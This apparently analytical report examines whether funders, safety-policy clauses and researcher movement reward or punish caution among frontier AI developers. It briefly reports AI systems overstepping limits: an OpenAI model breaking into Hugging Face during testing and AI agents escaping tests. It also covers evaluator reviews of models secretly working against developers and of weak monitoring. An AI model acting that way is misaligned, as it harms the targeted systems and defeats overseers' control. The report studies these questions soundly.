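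Shareholders would worry more about the company's position. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on AI benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, so a 90-day delay would erase between 16% and 29% of a lead. PitchBook also argues that business customers can't easily change supplier once they have built Anthropic's coding tools into their work, which would protect sales for longer. Still, if the delay left Anthropic permanently 5% smaller than it would have been, its shareholders would lose $75 billion at the offering valuation, ten times the lost sales. The 5% is invented, but a loss of that size is a reason why a board with plenty of cash might still refuse to wait. If all developers paused together, most of this larger loss would disappear, but the computing bills would remain.

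### How funders have used their influence

When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it asked investors not to back five rivals, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. That it could ask this of its funders suggests that more investors wanted to join the round than it had room for. By February 2026, however, TechCrunch counted at least a dozen OpenAI investors that had also invested in Anthropic.

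Funders with stakes in several developers have less reason to punish one that pauses. Suppose a pause costs Anthropic's shareholders $75 billion, and $60 billion of that goes to OpenAI's shareholders as customers switch. A fund that owns 1% of Anthropic alone loses $750 million, while one that also owns 1% of OpenAI loses a net $150 million. OpenAI's request would have kept its investors from holding stakes in its rivals, leaving them with strong reason to object if it fell behind. The spread of shared ownership may therefore have had the unintended effect of making it a little safer for a developer to hold back alone.

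Suppliers that invest in a developer also profit when it uses more computing power. Parekh notes that Nvidia is on both sides of the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose computing plans he puts at $750 billion. The chip designer AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply computing capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon has given Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Under such terms, a developer that wanted less computing power could find it harder to borrow.

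Anthropic has told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Forlini adds that they could put their own computing needs first or learn how Anthropic's business works from its usage. SpaceX has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. If Anthropic cut back, SpaceX would lose rental income, but its own AI developer would have a chance to catch up.

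Funders have rarely pressed AI developers for more caution. The clearest case came in October 2026, when Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked Anthropic to pause its share offering until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine oversees pension funds with $330 billion in assets. He argued partly on financial grounds, warning that a catastrophic accident after the listing could make the share price collapse, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026).

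Levine had little leverage over Anthropic. The city's existing stake in the company was worth less than $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. That is about 0.001% of Anthropic's May valuation. The pension funds could have refused to buy shares in the offering, but other buyers wanted more shares than Anthropic had first planned to sell.

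Anthropic contacted Levine within days of his warning, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). In the same week it brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an embedded evaluator, but Amodei had promised this a month earlier, so Levine deserves little credit for it. On November 2 Levine repeated his warning and also objected to shareholders' weak rights, as the Emirati newspaper البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reported. The offering went ahead about two weeks later.

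### Whether funders reward caution or tolerate it

The histories contain little sign that funders rewarded caution for its own sake by paying more for cautious developers than the developers' sales and technology could explain. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its valuation in the months after it refused the Department of War's terms and withheld Mythos. Safe Superintelligence raised money with no sales, but so did a startup that had made no promise to hold back. Caution may have helped Anthropic indirectly, by attracting customers who wanted a reliable supplier or by attracting researchers who built better models. In that case funders rewarded the sales and the models, and would not have rewarded caution that brought neither.

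The funding histories better fit the view that funders reward capability and tolerate caution. This would explain why both Anthropic and xAI raised money, and why OpenAI kept its backers through two pauses. It also fits the strong demand for Anthropic's shares after the company warned that it might withhold its products. But this evidence shows tolerance only for developers that were growing very quickly. Few investors leave a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose annualized revenue more than tripled in the three months around its two boldest decisions.

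Funders may also have seen only caution that required little sacrifice. The military contract was worth at most 1.4% of Anthropic's revenue, although the designation that followed put much more at risk. Anthropic withheld Mythos when it was short of computing power and could show the model to its largest backers. OpenAI's pauses totaled 25 days and followed break-ins that it had to deal with anyway. A developer that expected a longer delay to drive away its funders would not have tried one.

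If one developer paused for a long time while its rivals kept going, its next funding round would test whether funders tolerate caution even when it is costly. They would have shown that they do if the round raised about as much as the developer's sales would predict. Anthropic could provide quicker evidence because it is now listed, and its share price would react on the day it announced a delay. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic has no plan to slow down alone.

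## What developers' safety policies say about competitors

If a developer becomes less cautious before investors penalize it for caution, its funding rounds won't show a penalty. That change is easier to find in frontier safety policies, which set out how developers promise to handle dangerous models. Companies publish their revisions to these policies and often explain them, so readers can see whether a company weakened a promise and whether it cited competition as the reason.

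A frontier safety policy sets capability thresholds and lists the safeguards a developer must have before it releases a model that reaches one or continues training it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make biological weapons. The policies are mostly voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

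In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards.

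Such safeguards take a lot of computing power. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a model needs, and that OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do about 20% more training with the same chips.

### Permission to relax when a rival does

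When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added a clause saying it may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

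Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and a board committee oversees the process. The leaders, who feel competitive pressure most directly, therefore also decide whether a rival's conduct justifies an adjustment.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify this. These changes tightened OpenAI's practice and followed its own security failures rather than a change in its rivals' behavior.

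Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in February 2025, left more room to relax safeguards than OpenAI's and had no equivalent of OpenAI's four conditions. Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, made weaker commitments. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not the danger of people losing control of a model. Under its strictest rule, Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company couldn't reduce the risk. Once a rival had released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's would no longer be unique, so the rule could stop applying even without a clause about competitors.

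### How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures fell behind. The commitment didn't depend on what other developers did. The October 2024 version kept it in substance, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

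Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy over the next year. It doubled the time allowed between rounds of testing to six months, after missing the old deadline by three days. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That May, eight days before it first released a model under its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic says it lengthened the testing interval to allow better evaluations (Anthropic 2026), and it gave technical reasons for the other changes. It also added thresholds in this period, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. Competitive pressure may have influenced some of these decisions, but a company simply learning to run a new kind of policy could have made the same ones.

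Anthropic's rewrite of its policy on February 24, 2026, is much clearer evidence of adaptation, because the company named competition as its reason. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable and committed the company to pausing without them. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't commit to doing alone. According to Semafor, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

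Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the situation the company fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers carry on. The policy acknowledges that this "has not yet arisen", but Anthropic changed its promise because it expected this to happen.

Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms in the same week that it dropped the promise. A developer can evidently weaken its safety policy and still accept a large commercial risk, so the text of a policy is an imperfect guide to how cautious the company is.

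As part of the replacement, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It grades itself on the goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. The remaining promises to delay are in the policy's appendix on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those able to replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or to speed up AI progress dramatically.

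| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes |
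| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when delay would hurt Anthropic most. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix doesn't require it.

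### When the board and trust must approve

Anthropic may defend a risky decision by arguing that its models add little to the dangers other developers already pose, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. Normally the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve a risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

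The extra check is useful because this kind of argument can justify a lot of danger. Suppose a careless release by either of two developers creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and careless releases by both create a 12% chance. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds only 2 percentage points once the other has released its model, yet they would have avoided the entire 12% risk if both had held back.

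When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on the comparison, it must also explain publicly how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. But none of this applies if the company concludes that its models pose a low absolute risk, as it did in August 2026. Executives who want to avoid a difficult conversation with the trust therefore have a reason to reach that conclusion.

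### How matching can lower or raise safeguards

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, have safeguards that both score 80 out of 100, and each has a clause allowing it to relax to the other's level. B drops to 60 in a rush to meet a deadline, and A follows. After the deadline, B can stay at 60 without looking less careful than A. If either later slips to 50, the other can follow. Under these clauses, both can sink to the lowest level either has reached, even if both would have preferred 80.

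Suppose instead that each promises to match the stricter of the two. If B improves its safeguards to 90, A must follow. B also has less reason to fear the burden, because A will soon bear it too. Both can rise to the highest level that either one tries. Like the earlier clause, this one ties each developer's safeguards to its rival's, but it spreads improvements rather than lapses.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival should prevent a downward spiral, because only the safer of two developers can then relax, and only to slightly above the other's level. The condition works less well if each developer underestimates the other, which can easily happen because a company knows all of its own precautions but only the published part of its rivals'. Suppose A and B both start at a protection level of 80, each judges the other to be 5 points lower than it is, and each aims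 to stay 1 point ahead. A thinks B is at 75 and relaxes to 76. B then thinks A is at 71 and relaxes to 72, after which A relaxes to 68. Both keep getting less safe while each believes it is the more careful one. The clause's requirement that OpenAI confirm the facts and announce each adjustment is therefore important.

A third developer that makes no promises can also lower the standards of every developer whose policy allows it to relax them. Under Anthropic's appendix, one careless competitor is enough to release the company from its duty to match the careful ones, although Anthropic would still have to try to copy affordable improvements.

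Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies match each other's stronger safety practices even without a policy clause committing them to do so. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to adopt it. The spread of safety policies after Anthropic's first one fits his account, though governments also persuaded 16 companies to promise such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Permission to relax safeguards also spread, appearing in Anthropic's policy in October 2024, Google DeepMind's in February 2025 and OpenAI's in April 2025. The companies may have copied one another, or they may have responded separately to the same competitive pressure, in which case they would only appear to be herding.

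### Whether a conditional promise binds

Anthropic defends the 2026 policy by arguing that stopping alone would make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. OpenAI has come to a similar view. In late November 2026, it argued that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, and it proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It left open where the first threshold should be.

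The defense assumes that other developers would keep going at much the same speed, and that a careful company at the frontier does more good than harm, even though it speeds up the race. Amodei acknowledges a tension, since he thinks a leading company has the most influence over others but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". People who think Anthropic's presence mainly speeds up its rivals will find the argument unconvincing, even if they agree that Anthropic would lose its lead by pausing alone.

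Critics reply that the promise now lapses when it is most needed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz summarizes the change by saying that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". A developer with no serious competitor can wait without losing ground, so it hardly needs a promise to do so. The original commitment was valuable to outsiders because it applied even when waiting meant falling behind a competitor, and some people may have joined or trusted the company because of it.

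Game theory supports a more favorable view of conditional promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain a safe pace because each expects the other to speed up if it cheats. A firm that promised to hold back whatever its rival did would remove that deterrent. But for this to work, a firm must return to caution when its rival does. Anthropic's appendix partly meets this requirement, because the company's duty to match its competitors applies again once they all have strong safeguards. OpenAI's clause describes only how requirements may be relaxed.

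Anthropic has also gone beyond its written duties. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. He described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. The pause is evidence against the harshest reading of the 2026 rewrite, that Anthropic would never again hold back alone. But no clause appears to have required the pause, so Anthropic can end it without breaking a promise.

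### How far outsiders can check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times, with different levels of access. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the danger of a model secretly working against its developers. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They considered the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think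 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In a companion assessment, METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limits what the public can check, even when a developer shares non-public data with evaluators.

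On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model didn't meet the threshold. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but an earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that Anthropic might be about to meet the threshold.

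Anthropic also controls the definition of the threshold. In July it specified that AI must make overall progress dramatically faster than before, not just faster than it would otherwise have been. If progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI, and AI tools restored the old rate, that would not meet the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and this case might not lead to it. Still, a developer can postpone a duty by redefining the threshold as well as by weakening the safeguard, and readers are less likely to notice a changed definition. Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current on December 2.

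Anthropic's duty to match its competitors depends on whether they are equally careful, and outside reviews of one developer can't establish that. Suppose Anthropic has four careful competitors and an independent 70% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all four only 24% of the time. The rest of the time, the duty would not apply even though all four were careful. Embedded evaluators at all the developers could raise those odds if they were free to share what they found.

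## Hiring and resignations at AI developers

A developer that retains its funders and keeps its written promises can still fall behind if its researchers leave. Few people know how to train and improve a frontier model, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. A developer's caution can repel or attract these researchers, depending on what they want from an employer.

### What researchers give up for work they approve of

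Caution can make a developer less attractive to work for. Researchers want computing power for their experiments and the chance to work on the most advanced models, and a company that delays its models offers less of both. Much of their pay also comes in shares, so choosing a slower-growing employer could mean missing a large gain. Shares that Anthropic granted at its February 2026 valuation were worth roughly three times as much when the company went public in November.

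But some people accept lower pay for work they value. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured this among postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several job offers. Stern compared the offers each person received, because the most able scientists tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom, which would make comparing pay between scientists misleading.

Suppose a sought-after biologist can earn $100,000 at a firm that forbids publication or $75,000 at one that allows it, while a less sought-after biologist can earn $72,000 or $54,000. For each of them, the job that allows publication pays 25% less. But a researcher who saw only the first biologist's $75,000 offer and the second's $72,000 offer would conclude that firms that allow publication pay more.

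In the 1999 working-paper version, Stern estimated that firms that let their scientists publish paid 25% less on average. The result held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person. At that discount, a firm that stopped its scientists from publishing would have to raise their pay by a third (100/75) to remain as attractive.

*The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found large differences in how much compensation they wanted for giving up publishing. Some wanted none. Those who published mainly to advance knowledge wanted more than those who did it to improve their job prospects, and more able and better-trained scientists also wanted more. If AI researchers feel similarly about safety, a developer they approve of would have its biggest advantage in hiring the best of them.

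Neither study included questions about safety, though. Publishing helps a scientist's career even if they don't care about advancing knowledge, but working for a cautious developer may not. Caution can also conflict with the freedom to publish, since a developer may keep a discovery secret to avoid helping others build dangerous systems.

### The chatbot that Google would not release

Google lost two researchers after it refused to release their chatbot. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, describes how Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer pressed Google to open the program, later named LaMDA, to outside researchers and then to the public. Executives repeatedly refused, at least once saying that the chatbot didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai,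 asked the pair to stay but wouldn't promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, where users create and talk to chatbots with invented personalities.

Safety was only one of Google's reasons for the delay. According to Fox Business, executives also feared for the company's reputation and for its search advertising, which earned most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Futurism's *Bureaucracy Case Study* quotes Shazeer's later complaint that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". A Google spokesman defended the delay by citing the gap between a research prototype and a product people can safely use every day.

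Losing Shazeer was serious for Google because he had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. By March 2023 investors valued his start-up, Character.AI, at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed the start-up's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, about 1% of Google's annual revenue. Shazeer helped lead work on Google's Gemini models and then left for OpenAI in June 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported.

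Character.AI fared worse. Employees had worried about its effects on children even before the deal, according to The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning*. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide because of his intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. Other families also sued, and lawyers argued that Google shared the blame because the founders had developed the underlying technology there (Fortune, 2026). Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia, but the start-up filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In early December it announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval.

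Several things besides the lawsuits weakened Character.AI, so its bankruptcy was not simply a delayed reward for Google's caution. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and in its court filing it blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Dozens of employees had followed the founders to Google, as Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Late in 2025 the company also barred under-18s from open-ended chats, which made the product safer but must have driven some users away.

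The people who profited most from the start-up's early speed left before it failed. The 2024 deal bought out its investors, reportedly for about two and a half times what they had paid the year before, and the founders were back at Google when the first family sued. Someone deciding whether to leave a cautious employer for a faster one could conclude from Shazeer's career that leaving is profitable.

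Google also clashed with staff who wanted more caution. In 2018 employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. The company dropped the project and promised not to use AI in weapons, a promise it withdrew in 2025. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, left in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of programs like LaMDA. She said Google had fired her, which the company denied. Within about a year of her departure, Google also lost two prominent researchers who thought it was too cautious with this technology.

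### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's employees forced out most of the board in November 2023. On November 17, the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Over the next few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest funder, had offered them all jobs in a new unit with Altman. He returned to OpenAI less than a week after his dismissal.

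Safety's role in the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman is disputed, though people often describe the episode as a cautious board losing to a staff that wanted to move fast. Emmett Shear, the board's interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

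Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. She had also clashed with him over a paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, which had delayed releasing a chatbot. WilmerHale's conclusion doesn't contradict Toner's account, because a director who doesn't object to the speed of development may still dismiss a chief executive whose statements about safety she can't rely on.

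The employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value early that year, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Suppose an OpenAI employee agreed with the board but owned shares worth $2 million. If most of her colleagues left for Microsoft, her shares would be nearly worthless and the company would be empty, so she would want a job at Microsoft too. If the threat to leave succeeded, Altman would return, the share sale would go ahead, and she would be glad not to have opposed him. Signing was safer either way, as withdrawing is for a depositor in a bank run. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign and had no wish to work for Microsoft.

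The signatures are therefore weak evidence that employees opposed caution. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman but then signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Jan Leike, who led research with Sutskever on controlling future AI systems, publicly called on the board to resign, but six months later he left the company over safety concerns.

The reaction to the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 shows that a board's legal authority gives it little power if the staff can leave together. Employees signed a letter threatening to resign, and Microsoft's job offers made the threat credible. If a board wanted to pause development for a year, a funder that disliked the delay could make the same offer to the company's researchers. The board would be in a stronger position if it could explain its reasons, which OpenAI's directors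 did not do in any detail at the time.

### Researchers who left over too little caution

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to the team that Sutskever and Leike led. Both men left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI then broke up the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, estimated in August that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AI had left the company.

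Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in August, saying he wanted to focus on making AI behave as people intend. He added that OpenAI had not neglected that work. He left Anthropic after about six months. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, while Kokotajlo stopped working for developers and started the AI Futures Project. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left in October to do independent policy research.

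OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the policy became public, OpenAI dropped it and let him keep the shares. Most employees with doubts were presumably unwilling to give up that much money, so the number of resignations understates how many people were unhappy.

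These departures didn't obviously hurt OpenAI's business, and investors still seemed eager to fund it that October. A company that loses safety researchers may still release its next product on schedule, while losing people such as Shazeer, who build the models themselves, can slow it down directly. Resignations over carelessness may therefore hurt a developer less than the same number of resignations over caution.

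Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that can improve itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports his view that OpenAI's employees had not grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's employees understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

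According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the safety work at both companies was inadequate against the competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Leike had moved to a more careful developer, but Coxon said he was leaving the industry. He quit two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep), as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

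Two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that concern rises with seniority. He said developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

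Coxon's resignation is very unlikely to have slowed Anthropic's work. But his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and four days later Dario Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that both events fed. Coxon may have hastened Amodei's call, but Amodei already had other reasons to make it: AI agents had escaped from tests that summer, and employees had published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

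### Retention, pay and movement between developers

Individual resignations attract attention partly because they are unusual, so figures for whole companies are a better guide to where researchers prefer to work. The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that uses its data on careers to help the companies it invests in recruit staff. It counted how many of the people each developer hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The table's last column repeats the Future of Life Institute's grades from December 2025.

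| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure, 2025 (Zeki) | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | C |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | C+ |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | D |

Anthropic kept the largest share of the people it hired, and Meta, which has the worst safety grade, kept the smallest. But OpenAI shares the top safety grade with Anthropic and kept a far smaller share. The two-point retention gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind means little, because Anthropic was very small when it hired these people. If it hired 200, two points amount to four employees.

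SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. SignalFire attributed part of this to Anthropic being "the hot new startup" and DeepMind having a larger, long-serving team, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If the ratios count people, company size alone would strongly affect them. For example, if one developer has four times as many engineers as another, and all are equally likely to switch, four would move to the smaller company for each one who moves to the larger.

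Growth also inflates Zeki's figures, since a company that hires quickly will have many hires per departure even if many people quit. Zeki's average growth rates since 2022 allow a rough correction. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by 97% a year, which implies about 118 hires and 21 departures for every 100 people at the start of a year. Anthropic's grew by 152%, which implies about 159 hires and only 7 departures. If Anthropic had lost 21 people too, it would have made about 8 hires per departure instead of 22. Anthropic's staff do seem unusually reluctant to leave, though many were new and still waiting for their shares to vest.

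Researchers had reasons other than safety to join Anthropic. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, which had the worst safety grade in the table, and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Frustration at being behind gives researchers a reason to leave a cautious developer.

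DeepMind had also made itself less attractive to researchers by restricting publication. In 2025 it introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers, to stop rivals from profiting from its research. One former engineer complained that researchers who had joined for the science were building products instead. The biologists Stern studied would have wanted higher pay in return for such limits on publishing. A developer that kept research secret for safety rather than competitive reasons would probably annoy the same people.

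Pay offers test loyalty more directly. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited for a new AI division, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses, though a Meta executive replied that such sums were for a few senior posts. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. He said employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop.

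This fits Stern's finding that people will accept lower pay for work they believe in. But it also fits self-interest, because Anthropic's valuation rose about sixfold between March 2025 and February 2026. A researcher who turned down Meta's cash for Anthropic's shares may have chosen the better-paid job. Separating the two motives would require evidence on who stays at a careful developer when its shares are falling.

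Anthropic's appeal to people who care about its mission may also weaken as it grows. SignalFire (2026) found that frontier developers' staffing increasingly resembles that of large technology companies, with similar shares of people in sales, marketing and design. People in these jobs can find similar work at many other companies and may care less about how a developer handles danger. SignalFire published no new retention figures for individual developers.

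Surveys suggest that a cautious developer has many potential recruits. AI Impacts, a research group, polled machine-learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. In its 2023 survey, about 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Fewer than one in five invitees responded to each survey, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Respondents could also want more safety research without being willing to give up a quarter of their pay for it. A version of *The Price of Silence* in which AI researchers chose between a careful employer and a better-paying one would be more informative.

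### When cautious staff gather in one place

Leike's move to Anthropic strengthened its safety research and weakened that of his former employer. Coxon left the industry, so no other developer gained from his skills or his doubts. The table compares the two kinds of departure using two hypothetical developers, A and B, which each start with 100 researchers, 40 of them cautious.

| | Cautious researchers at A | Cautious researchers at B | Cautious share of both |
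|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40% |
| 20 cautious researchers move from B to A | 60 of 120 (50%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 40% |
| 20 cautious researchers leave B and the industry | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 33% |

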